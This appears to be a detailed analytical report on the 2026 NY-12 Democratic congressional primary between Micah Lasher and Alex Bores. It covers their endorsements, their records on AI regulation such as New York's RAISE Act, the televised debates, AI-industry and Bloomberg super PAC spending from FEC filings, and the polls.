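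Jewish audiences responded well to Lasher. At a community forum in May, he drew applause for promising another 44 years as "a proud Zionist Jew", and on election night his supporters cheered loudly when he thanked rabbis and Jewish community leaders. But those crowds had chosen to hear him, so their reactions are weak evidence of how Jewish Democrats in general voted. Bores also had pro-Israel supporters, and the two men's positions on Israel were so close that a voter who cared mainly about that issue had little reason to prefer either. In June, at B'nai Jeshurun, an Upper West Side synagogue, Lasher said he felt "exhausted" by how "obsessed" the political conversation had become with Israel.

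### Mamdani's neutrality

Mayor Zohran Mamdani endorsed nobody in NY-12, although he had moved into the mayor's official residence on the Upper East Side and could vote in the district. He did endorse Lander in the 10th District, Avila Chevalier in the 13th and Claire Valdez in the 7th. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) reported that Julie Menin, the City Council speaker and another Upper East Sider, also made no endorsement in NY-12.

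Most observers had expected Mamdani to stay neutral because no leading candidate was running as the candidate of the left. His support would still have been valuable. In the first round of the 2025 mayoral primary, Cuomo led in NY-12 with 37%, followed by Mamdani with 33% and Lander with 21%. Mamdani and Lander, who had endorsed each other, together won more than half of the first-choice votes. Cuomo won the district in the general election, but Republicans and independents could vote in it too, so the result made the district's Democrats look more hostile to Mamdani than they were.

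Lasher kept on good terms with Mayor Mamdani. They had served together in the Assembly, and Lasher supported Mamdani after Mamdani won the Democratic nomination for mayor, while urging him to better understand what Israel meant to Jewish New Yorkers. Hoylman-Sigal told reporters on election night that Lasher would be a bridge between Mamdani and the Jewish community.

Lasher also hired Morris Katz, one of Mamdani's advisers, as a media strategist. City & State reported that Katz was rallying support for him. Because Katz was working for Lasher, his efforts are weak evidence of what Mamdani wanted, though some voters may have seen them as a hint about the mayor's preference.

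Mayor Mamdani's neutrality probably suited Lasher, who could have lost some of Cuomo's voters if Mamdani had endorsed him, and progressives if Mamdani had endorsed Bores. Nichols suggested that Mamdani's silence might also make Nadler's endorsement matter more.

### Bores's coalition

Bores presented himself as a fresher face who had stood up to powerful interests (Fortune, 2026). Carolyn Maloney endorsed him (New York Daily News, 2026), renewing her 2022 contest with Nadler through younger candidates.

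His biggest advantage was organized labor. He had the backing of the city's United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the state teachers' union, the City University faculty union and District Council 37, which represents city workers. Nichols also listed endorsements from the firefighters' union, the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union (RWDSU) and the state AFL-CIO, and CWA District 1's *2026 Endorsements* shows that the communications workers' union endorsed him too. Unions can send members to canvass and vouch for a candidate to members who live in the district.

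Several of these unions had supported Lasher in his 2024 Assembly race. His campaign's *Micah Lasher Endorsed by Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union* listed the RWDSU and both teachers' unions among his supporters. City & State attributed the UFT's choice of Bores in 2026 to Lasher's past work for charter schools. But the UFT knew about that work when it endorsed Lasher in 2024, so Bores's own appeal must have mattered too. The union's president, Michael Mulgrew, praised Bores's record on public education and his willingness to stand up to technology billionaires.

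LGBTQ leaders were divided. Lasher had prominent gay officials on his side, and his campaign named Hoylman-Sigal and Glick when it called him "the overwhelming choice of community leaders and activists." "Overwhelming" was an exaggeration, since the Stonewall Democrats, Equality New York and the Jim Owles Liberal Democratic Club all endorsed Bores, and Tom Duane, the first openly gay state senator, chose Schwalbe.

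Abundance NY, a group that supports denser housing, endorsed both front-runners and told its followers to vote for either, according to Sway's *Micah C. Lasher*.

Bores's coalition was at least as politically mixed as Lasher's, with both pro-Israel moderates and progressive groups critical of Israel. His promise to be tough on AI companies appealed to both. Our Revolution, which has ties to Senator Bernie Sanders, endorsed Bores for taking on "the oligarchy", though its director, Joseph Geevarghese, admitted that Bores was probably not the first person who came to mind as a "leftist progressive". Sanders did not endorse anyone in the race.

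## Lasher's record and promises on AI regulation

NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* called AI regulation the "central pillar" of Bores's campaign. Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's RAISE Act and sponsored AI bills of his own, but he said much less about what he would do about AI in Congress. Still, by June he was telling voters that he was the one who had voted consistently to regulate AI.

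### The RAISE Act

Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the act, which the Legislature passed in June 2025. They aimed it at the few companies that build the most powerful AI systems, known as frontier models. The June version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a computing cost over $100 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. It also covered models made by distillation, which means using a frontier model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

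That version required large developers to publish safety plans and barred them from releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk, which Tech Brew (2025) summarized as mass casualties or billion-dollar damages. The ban was the toughest part of the bill because it would have let the state act against a dangerous model even if the company had filed all its paperwork.

Hochul took six months to sign the RAISE Act. In early December she sent back a marked-up text that drew on SB 53, California's new AI safety law, as AI companies and startups had urged her to do, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She negotiated with the sponsors and signed the act that month. The agreed changes became law in 2026 through a chapter amendment, a second bill that rewrites one the governor has already signed. Hochul never publicly explained why she wanted the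 changes. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) suggests that the California approach seemed less likely to provoke the industry.

The final law applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and offers it in New York. These companies must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. A company that only uses other companies' models, or builds applications on them, is exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A bank that screens loan applicants with another company's AI therefore has no duties under the law.

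The strictest rules cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish how they test their models for safety, reduce risks, respond to incidents and protect their systems from hackers. Each company chooses its own methods but must follow what it publishes, including for models it uses only internally. Companies must also tell the state about severe incidents, mainly those involving death, injury or major economic damage. Deceptive behavior by a model also counts if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

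New York gives companies 72 hours to disclose an incident, while California allows 15 days, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can add its own transparency rules. Large developers pay for the oversight.

The negotiations removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and narrowed the incident reporting. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company that barely meets the law's revenue test for large developers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. That test replaced one based on computing, so a young company that spends heavily on training but does not yet sell much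 now escapes the strictest rules.

By the time it became law, the act had also lost the outside audits and whistleblower protections included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

In May 2026 Bores told a panel of local journalists that Hochul's edits "did significantly water down the bill" and that the law "doesn't go far enough", according to the New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026). He still called it the strongest AI safety law in the country, and said he was embarrassed for the country that this was so. His claim that the law is the strongest is mostly right, because New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's and its new office can write rules. But California's law gives new protection to whistleblowers at AI companies,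 and New York's does not, perhaps because the state's existing whistleblower law already covers them.

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody could judge its results during the campaign. Phillips-Robins and Singer also point out that neither state has worked out what officials should do with the companies' reports. Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by AI executives and investors, ran ads in the district claiming that the act would "crush jobs". That claim is hard to believe, because both versions of the act covered only companies building the largest models.

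### Lasher's bills and Bores's objections

LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06453*, a page on a legislation tracker, lists Bores as the RAISE Act's primary sponsor and Lasher as one of 46 co-sponsors, three of them Republicans. Lasher therefore supported the act, but so did dozens of his colleagues, and a co-sponsor need not have written any of the bill. The list does not include floor votes, though it would be odd for a co-sponsor to vote no.

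His own bills dealt with more ordinary uses of AI. Dollars & Sense's *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard* describes four of them:

- a bill to study AI's effect on jobs in New York
- a bill to limit banks' use of AI in lending decisions
- a bill to restrict employers' use of AI in hiring
- a bill to protect health data

These proposals would regulate companies that the RAISE Act exempts. A bank or employer can do a lot of harm with a model far less advanced than frontier models, for instance by rejecting applicants for reasons nobody can explain to them.

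The same article, citing Politico, says that Bores was often the only Democrat to vote against Lasher's bills, mostly because he thought them too broad. The economist who wrote it had just hosted a fundraiser for Lasher, but still concedes that Bores "could have a legitimate concern", since well-meant laws are often badly designed or impossible to enforce. The economist doubts that Lasher's bills had such flaws because of his long experience in government. The article does not examine the wording of the bills, which is what Bores objected to.

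A similar bill, debated in the State Senate in June 2026, shows what "too broad" can mean. It would require companies to report how AI was affecting their hiring and business practices, with an annual summary from the state Labor Department. The Post-Journal (2026) reported that one senator, Borrello, called it "very onerous" and objected to the fine of $500 a day for companies that did not report. He asked whether using ChatGPT for his marketing instead of hiring someone would count. The question is fair, because a company trying to fill in the form honestly would need an answer.

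Bores's own plan for Congress included company reports on AI-related job changes, so he can't have objected to the basic idea. His dispute with Lasher over jobs was probably about drafting.

Bores's own bills make it hard to accept the *Dollars & Sense* article's further suggestion that he held a "more Libertarian view", in which innovators need protection from government. In January 2025, long before the race began, he introduced the New York Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Act, which would stop companies from using algorithms to discriminate against protected classes, according to LegiPlex's *Alex Bores Authored & Sponsored Legislation*. That June he co-sponsored a broader bill on algorithmic discrimination, which would require independent audits of high-risk AI systems and let both individuals and the attorney general sue. Businesses tend to fight private lawsuits harder than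 almost any other means of enforcement, so his support for the bill suggests he did not want to leave everyday AI unregulated.

Bores also told the New York Editorial Board that he had passed two bills on the use of AI in political ads. He wanted Waymo to keep testing its driverless cars in the city but had no confidence that a mass rollout would go well. He had once been stuck in one for 10 or 12 minutes in Los Angeles when light rain stopped the company's cars.

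The Legislature passed several more AI bills in the last weeks of the primary campaign. One, from Bores and State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, would stop chatbots from simulating emotion to form a false companionship with children, giving them unsupervised therapy or encouraging self-harm. Another, from Bores and Gounardes, would make developers disclose information about their training data. City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) also covered a five-year ban on selling toys with chatbots in them and a bill requiring news organizations to disclose their use of generative AI. Bores was a lead sponsor of two of these four bills and Lasher of none. The roundup leaves out many bills, so it is only a rough guide to who was doing most of the Legislature's work on AI.

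### The data center moratorium

Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Lasher supported a moratorium on building data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI. These centers use so much electricity that they can strain the grid and raise other customers' bills. The article does not specify which moratorium he supported, and two very different ones were under discussion.

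The first was a state measure, a one-year moratorium on large new data centers that the Legislature passed (Reisman and French, *New York lawmakers push aggressive tech regulations amid rising public skepticism*). It needed Hochul's approval, and in October Gonzalez was still urging her to sign the Legislature's data center and chatbot bills (*New York still needs more AI regulation*, 2026).

The other was a federal bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on March 25. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, the day after the primary. The bill would stop the construction of new data centers and the expansion of existing ones across the country. The ban would last until Congress passed a comprehensive law on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces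 House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Ocasio-Cortez's office. Congress has found it very hard to pass tech laws of any kind, so the ban could last many years.

Lasher probably meant New York's one-year pause, since he was in the Legislature that passed it. But someone who supports that pause might well oppose an open-ended national ban, so his position on it does not show how he would vote in the House.

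Both moratoriums were stricter than what Bores wanted. He described the state's grid as badly outdated and believed AI companies had almost unlimited money and would pay for speed. Under his proposal, a company would move to the front of the line for permits and grid connections if it used a very high share of renewable energy, paid for the upgrades its data center needed and paid a premium toward the rest of the grid. He called this "a narrow path" but thought ignoring it would be "a climate mistake". The policy would have to be federal, because companies could otherwise play states off against each other.

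The same problem weakens a moratorium in a single state. A company that cannot build in New York can build in Pennsylvania, and New York then gets neither the new power lines nor the tax revenue. But a pause protects ratepayers immediately, while Bores's system would protect them only if Congress passed it and regulators set the price high enough. Voters who mainly wanted fewer data centers had more reason to choose Lasher.

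### Bores's plan and Lasher's platform

Bores published a 43-point AI plan on February 12, 2026, and later added a separate plan for an "AI dividend". The table compares the first plan's main proposals, as Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) summarized them, with the closest item in Lasher's record.

| Subject | Bores's plan for Congress | Lasher's record or position |
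|---|---|---|
| Children | Age checks and parental consent for AI tools, safety rules for chatbots, a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material | No proposal on his campaign's April platform page |
| Consumers | A national data privacy law, consumer rights over AI and data, penalties for malicious deepfakes | State bills on AI in bank lending and on health data |
| Work | Company reports on AI-related job changes, tax incentives for retraining, a dividend funded by taxing large AI companies | State bills to study AI's effect on jobs and restrict its use in hiring |
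| Data centers | No rate increases for residents to pay for them, private money for grid upgrades | A moratorium |
| Frontier models | Independent safety tests, mandatory reports of cybersecurity incidents, common standards with allies | Co-sponsor of the RAISE Act |

The right-hand column is mostly state legislation. It is decent evidence of what Lasher might support in Congress, but he had not promised to turn any of it into federal law. His campaign's online platform page had 12 sections in April, on subjects from housing to foreign policy, and none was about AI. He does not seem to have published a detailed AI plan before the primary.

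Lasher wasn't pressed much on AI, either. Saltonstall didn't ask about it when he interviewed him for West Side Rag that month, and one reader complained in the comments that Lasher's platform "conspicuously ignores AI and big tech regulation". Lasher told Saltonstall which two bills he would introduce first, and neither concerned AI.

Bores's 43-point plan was more ambitious than the law he had passed. Independent safety testing, for example, would go well beyond the RAISE Act, which lets companies choose their own methods. It would also give outsiders a say in whether a model was safe, though how much would depend on who picked the testers and what happened after a bad result. The plan's weakness was that it needed Congress to pass it. Axios noted that members had been trying and failing to pass a national privacy law for more than a decade, and a freshman could not change that alone.

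The two men also seem to have worried about different things. Lasher's bills dealt with harms to workers, borrowers and patients. Bores covered many of the same harms but also took seriously the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity. When the journalist Ben Smith pressed him for a probability in May, Bores would not give his own but agreed that 10% was a reasonable estimate. He argued that any risk "measurable in percentage points" deserved the federal government's attention. But he also said he used AI all the time and hoped it would help people with autoimmune diseases such as his mother's multiple sclerosis. He estimated that about 10% of Americans wanted to go back to a world without AI, another 10% wanted no rules at all, and the remaining 80%, including him, were somewhere in between.

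A new House member's most pressing AI vote could be on preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. Two attempts to bar state AI regulation failed in Congress in 2025, and that December President Trump promised federal rules and draft legislation in an executive order. Phillips-Robins and Singer judge that only Congress is likely to be able to override the RAISE Act. Short of an override, the act lets New York accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own.

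Bores wanted one national framework for most questions but thought states should usually be free to pass stronger rules. Leading the Future also said it wanted a national framework, and Bores replied that if it were sincere, it would be supporting him. Lasher's platform page did not mention preemption. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and defended state power against Trump, so he would presumably have opposed a federal law that overrode the act without replacing it. It is much harder to guess whether he would have accepted an end to state rules in exchange for decent federal ones.

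### The June debates

The first televised debate, on PIX 11 on June 4, opened with a question about protecting jobs from AI. Within 30 seconds Lasher was talking about Bores. He said that only one candidate on the stage, and not Bores, had stood up to Big Tech for more than a decade, had "voted consistently for regulation of artificial intelligence" and had no big AI company behind him, according to City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate*. Lasher used almost the same words when a guest at the fundraiser described in *Dollars & Sense* asked for his position on AI, and he did not explain either time what he would do.

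The phrase "more than a decade" is the weakest part of the claim, because Lasher spent about three of those years at Sidewalk Labs, a Google sister company, defending its plan to collect data in public spaces.

Lasher's claim about votes is stronger. If *Dollars & Sense* is right, Bores voted against several AI bills that Lasher had sponsored and nearly every other Democrat supported. But Lasher had been in the Assembly for only about 17 months, so he had had little time to vote inconsistently. A perfect voting record is also weak evidence that the bills were good. Bores had opposed some AI rules that he considered badly drafted, but he had also got the state's most important AI law through the Legislature. Voters who wanted AI regulated could reasonably care more about that law than about his votes against other bills.

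Lasher was right that an AI company was backing Bores, because a super PAC linked to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was spending to elect him. A super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, was also spending to elect Bores. Lasher conceded that another AI company's spending against Bores was "bad" but accused him of telling "half the story" (Izaguirre, 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*). Bores answered that OpenAI would be thrilled if any of his opponents won. That was a fair reply, because OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was a major funder of Leading the Future. Ads that hurt Bores also helped Lasher, who was narrowly ahead of him in the polls, whether or not Lasher wanted the help.

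During one commercial break, three of the five ads were about Bores. One, from Leading the Future's affiliate Think Big, called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests, and the other two defended him.

Lasher also pointed out that Stand With Crypto, a pro-crypto group, had given Bores an "A" rating. The rating is evidence of Bores's views on cryptocurrency, and perhaps of why Larsen liked him, but it is not evidence that he would be lenient with AI companies. Bores did not really explain the rating. He dismissed the attacks as MAGA talking points and complained that "the Trump disinformation is coming from inside the party." The rating and the spending were both real, so "disinformation" was the wrong word for them, though Lasher's inference that Bores would be beholden to his supporters was disputable.

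Schlossberg argued that Bores's approach to regulation was "a dream come true" for tech companies because it gave them too much control, and that voters should ask whether their regulators were "disinterested". The final RAISE Act does let the companies choose their own safety methods, but the Legislature had passed a tougher bill, which the industry lobbied to soften. Bores's plan for independent testing would also take some control away from the companies.

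Conway called the evening a "triangular firing squad". Lasher continued his criticism afterward, telling reporters that Bores was "doing a very good job perpetrating a fraud on the voters". That accusation went too far, because Bores's work on AI regulation was on the public record and had begun well before the super PACs took any interest in him.

At the June 9 debate, Lasher turned to Bores's years at the data analytics company Palantir. "I chose public service. You chose Palantir," he said, according to Goldiner in *NY's 12th District candidates Lasher, Bores and Schlossberg spar over AI*. Bores replied that he had been "leading the fight in regulating this technology" while Congress was "missing the boat".

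Bores worked at Palantir for four years and said he quit over its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York’s AI regulations* gave the same reason in March 2025, six months before Nadler announced his retirement, so the explanation predates the campaign. Leading the Future had already run an ad in February 2026 calling Bores a hypocrite over Palantir, although one of the network's donors was Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder. Lasher's version of the attack also had a problem, because his years in consulting and at Sidewalk Labs were not public service either.

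## Outside spending and the polls

Super PACs had been spending on the NY-12 primary for months before Lasher and Bores argued about them on television. Groups funded by the AI industry spent about $27 million on ads and other messages about Bores, roughly $19 million supporting him and $8 million opposing him. Michael Bloomberg paid for a separate effort to elect Lasher.

Most of these figures come from reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Groups must report their "independent expenditures", meaning payments for messages that urge people to vote for or against a candidate. They report spending on lawyers, consultants and other running costs separately, so the published totals for a race usually exclude it.

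### Leading the Future's attack on Bores

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). One of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, came from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a critic of the industry, accused Leading the Future of copying Fairshake's negative ads, which it said had hidden the industry's real goals from voters.

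Bores learned on November 16 that the group had made him its main target and would spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later it threatened to spend at least $10 million, according to Bores (2026), in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*. It spent less than that. Its affiliate Think Big, which ran the campaign against him, had reported spending $8.16 million against Bores by December 2026, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), which compiles the committee's FEC filings. Think Big supported 16 other candidates and opposed only Bores, who accounted for 43% of its independent expenditures.

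Almost all of Think Big's money came from Leading the Future, whose main donors were Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Andreessen Horowitz gave as a company, while Brockman and Joe Lonsdale gave as individuals. City & State listed OpenAI among the winners on primary night, but neither NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* nor Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report, names OpenAI itself as a donor. The phrase "OpenAI's money" therefore loosely describes money from its president and one of its investors.

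An early Think Big ad argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". The ads about Palantir and super PAC support for Bores probably suited a Democratic primary better, since few Manhattan Democrats were likely to worry about rules for AI developers.

Bores faced $8 million in opposition spending even though Lasher, his main rival, had co-sponsored the same law. Molly White, an independent researcher, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI legislation. She thought the super PACs on both sides mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates.

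Think Big had spent $1,217,294 by February 13, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists three more purchases on March 2, totaling about $317,000. The total reached $4.17 million in early June and $7.6 million by June 17, so nearly half of the money was spent in the last three weeks.

### The groups that supported Bores

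Money for Bores began arriving within a month of the threat. On December 15, Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, gave $50,000 to a new super PAC called Dream NYC. He added $240,000 in February, according to Campaign Finance Dashboard (2026), a site that compiles FEC data. Dylan Mavrides, a trader at the financial firm Jane Street, gave $100,000. These were personal donations. Dream NYC spent about $1.84 million in total, all of it for Bores.

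In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a nonprofit founded to campaign for AI safety rules. Its founders are former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Public First Action is tied to three super PACs, one for each party and one bipartisan, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The Democratic one, Jobs and Democracy PAC, entered the race on February 19 with $450,000 for Bores. By then, his opponents had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

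Jobs and Democracy PAC became the biggest spender in the primary. It reported spending $15.03 million to support Bores, 81% of its independent expenditures in the 2026 elections, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Public First Action and its affiliates supplied nearly all of the PAC's money. Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic, personally gave $100,000.

Nobody outside the network can tell how much of the $15 million came from Anthropic, because Public First Action does not have to name its donors. Citation Needed, which tracks the tech industry's election spending, describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder. But Carson said the project had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic's $20 million arrived (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*). If so, Anthropic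 provided 40% of the first $50 million. By the end of June, Public First Action had reported raising $80 million, and Anthropic's share of the later money is unknown. Calling the network Anthropic-backed is fair, but the filings do not support claims that Anthropic itself spent the whole amount on Bores.

The network's ads presented the attacks on Bores as a reason to vote for him. A news report quoted by the link blog skybrian describes ads that accused "rightwing billionaires" of trying to buy the seat and praised Bores for "standing up to Big Tech". In the last two weeks of the campaign, Jobs and Democracy PAC bought television time, online ads, newspaper ads, digital billboards and $3,330 of advertising on a truck, according to Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* (2026).

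Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, funded another group, You Can Push Back, with $3.5 million of his own money. He said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples" of candidates who wanted regulation. News reports in mid-June described the money as a pledge, but You Can Push Back's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the group had received it by the end of April.

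The same report lists only $1.9 million in independent expenditures. Another $1.04 million went to operating costs, including $350,000 for "field program consulting" and $250,000 for campaign consulting. Field programs normally involve knocking on doors or making calls, so some of this money may well have helped Bores without appearing in the usual totals.

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives formed in June, was the last outside group to enter the race. It spent $285,000 supporting Bores, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Its backers included union members, progressives, AI safety researchers, current and former OpenAI employees, and John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. People with ties to OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz were thus paying for ads both for and against Bores. The journalist Whitney Curry Wimbish reported that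 the group's first purchase was two videos about how badly AI billionaires wanted to stop him.

### Bloomberg's super PAC

Lasher had one large outside supporter. Bloomberg was the only donor to Stand for New York PAC, giving $5 million by the end of March and another $5 million in May, according to the group's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). The group spent about $2.8 million on independent expenditures before April and $4.7 million between April 1 and June 3. Its purchases included direct mail and an $803,662 media buy on June 3.

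Bloomberg gave the group the widely reported $10 million, but the group probably spent a little less than that on ads. It also paid for research, lawyers and consultants, and had $1.27 million left on June 3. That cash, the June 3 media buy and its earlier independent expenditures total about $9.6 million, roughly the most it could have spent on ads unless Bloomberg gave more later.

No AI-funded group appears to have spent directly for Lasher. The December lists of candidates supported by Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC do not include him, and Rogelberg found that no AI company had spent heavily on him. Public First wanted Bores to win but had no objection to Lasher, whom Carson called "very good on AI issues too".

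### Adding up the filings

The table gives each group's independent expenditures in early June and in the latest available count. The early figures for the AI groups come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

| Group | Main source of money | Side | Early June | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against Bores | $4.17 million | $8.16 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First Action and affiliates | For Bores | $3.01 million | $15.03 million |
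| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | For Bores | $1.90 million | About $1.98 million |
| Dream NYC | Daniel Ziegler and other individuals | For Bores | $0.58 million | $1.84 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers, union members, progressives | For Bores | None | $0.29 million |
| Stand for New York PAC | Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | $7.55 million | Up to about $10 million |

The four groups supporting Bores spent about $19.1 million, which matches Rogelberg's $19 million. City & State's figure of about $18 million came from a Politico count on primary night that covered only the Anthropic-linked groups and Larsen's. Those groups' latest total is $18.9 million, so late filings could explain the difference.

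On primary night, NOTUS put Public First's spending at roughly $13 million, about $2 million below the latest count. Late or corrected filings are again the most likely reason. The $13 million figure is consistent with the $18 million figure if Politico counted all $3.5 million that Larsen gave, since that amount, Dream NYC's spending and the $13 million add up to $18.3 million.

The table adds up to about $37.3 million, while Campbell and Wuthmann reported a total of more than $39 million. Smaller groups with no tie to AI account for part of the gap. In early June, City & State counted $6.3 million spent for Bores, about $800,000 more than the AI groups had spent for him by then, and $129,000 against Lasher. That still leaves roughly $1 million unexplained. Campbell and Wuthmann's estimate of "more than $20 million" from AI-funded groups was correct but low. Spending by AI-funded groups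 comes to about $27.3 million in the latest filings, or 70% of Campbell and Wuthmann's overall total.

### What the candidates raised

The campaigns themselves had much less money. According to The Candidate's *2026 NY-12 U.S. House Race*, whose figures appear to run through March, George Conway had raised $3.23 million, Bores $2.87 million, Jack Schlossberg $2.30 million, Lasher $2.07 million and Nina Schwalbe about $402,000. The groups supporting Bores went on to spend more than six times what his campaign had raised by then, and Bloomberg gave nearly five times what Lasher's campaign had raised.

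City & State (2026) found in February that, of the four leading campaigns, Lasher's had the highest share of donations from the district, Manhattan, the city and the state. About 5% of Bores's donations from inside the district came from current or former Palantir employees.

Bores also raised money from people who work at AI companies. By early June, Anthropic employees had given his campaign $186,000, Google employees $73,800 and OpenAI employees $57,500. Microsoft and Meta employees gave smaller amounts, bringing the total from the five companies to about $357,000. The donations show that some OpenAI employees disagreed with their company's president about Bores.

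### The polls beside the spending

By early March, the Leading the Future network had spent $1.95 million against Bores, and groups supporting him had spent $602,208. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* published three private polls from around that time, without sample sizes or margins of error:

- Public First's poll had Bores at 20%, Lasher at 19%, Schlossberg at 18% and Conway at 13%.
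- Leading the Future's poll had Schlossberg at 23%, Conway at 13%, Bores at 11% and Lasher at 6%.
- Conway's campaign had Schlossberg at 25% and Bores at 11%.

Each sponsor had an interest in the result. Public First wanted donors and voters to think Bores could win, while Leading the Future wanted to show that its ads were working. But the first two polls disagreed even more about Lasher, by 13 points, although neither group was spending on him. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large in polls of ordinary size, so the pollsters probably reached different sorts of voters or asked the question differently. Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, had Lasher well ahead at the time.

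Emerson College Polling conducted the best public poll, surveying 425 likely Democratic primary voters on May 16 and 17 for the television station PIX 11. Lasher had 22%, Bores 20%, Schlossberg 11% and Conway 10%, with 32% undecided. Our Town's *NY-12 Candidates Battle It Out at “Fiesty” Democratic Debate* (2026) reported 9% for Conway, possibly because of rounding, and 3% for Schwalbe.

Emerson's margin of error was 4.8 points for each candidate's share. The margin on the gap between two candidates is larger, about 6 points here, so the poll could not show whether Lasher or Bores was ahead. Bores led 27% to 19% among men, and Lasher led 24% to 15% among women. Both had support across age groups, while Conway's came mostly from voters aged 60 and over. These subgroups were small, so their figures are less reliable.

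On June 11, AARP released a poll of likely Democratic primary voters aged 50 and over. Lasher had 32%, Bores 21%, Conway 13% and Schlossberg 9%, and a fifth of respondents were undecided, according to PoliticsNY's *NY-12* (2026). The poll can't be compared directly with Emerson's because it left out everyone under 50.

The early ads' effect is unclear from the polls, because the two from March differed. If Leading the Future's poll was right, Bores gained nine points by mid-May while Think Big was attacking him, but if Public First's was right, his support did not change. The effect of Bloomberg's money is similarly unclear, since Lasher gained either 16 points or three, depending on the March poll used. Lasher's biggest endorsements also came that spring, so even reliable polls could not have separated their effect from that of the ads.

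The effect of the late spending is even harder to judge. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows that the PAC had spent $3,904,459 on Bores by June 5. It spent about $11 million more after that, nearly three-quarters of its eventual total, some of it after early voting began on June 13. The Verge Today (2026) found no new public polls after Emerson's except ones that used prediction-market data, but it overlooked AARP's poll of older voters. No public survey of the whole electorate therefore measured the race just before and just after the biggest burst of advertising.

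Lasher finished about 17 points above his share in the Emerson poll and Bores about 15 points above his, so the late money for Bores did not close the gap in that poll. But Bores might have done worse without it, especially as Think Big was also spending heavily in those weeks.

AARP's poll found Lasher 11 points ahead among voters over 50. If they cast about 73% of the ballots, as in recent primaries, that lead was worth 8 points overall, twice his final margin. Either Bores was far ahead among younger voters or he gained ground in the last two weeks, but the poll cannot show which.

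The evidence is better that the attacks on Bores brought in money to defend him. Larsen said he got involved because of the attacks, and Carson's super PAC operation and Guardrails Alliance both existed to oppose Leading the Future. The timing also fits, since Leading the Future threatened Bores a month before Ziegler's first donation and three months before Jobs and Democracy PAC's first ads. Bores might have attracted some of this money anyway because of the RAISE Act, but probably much less than $19 million.

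## The vote, district by district

The polls closed at 9 p.m. on June 23, and the Associated Press called the race for Lasher just after 10, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported that he led Bores 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted.

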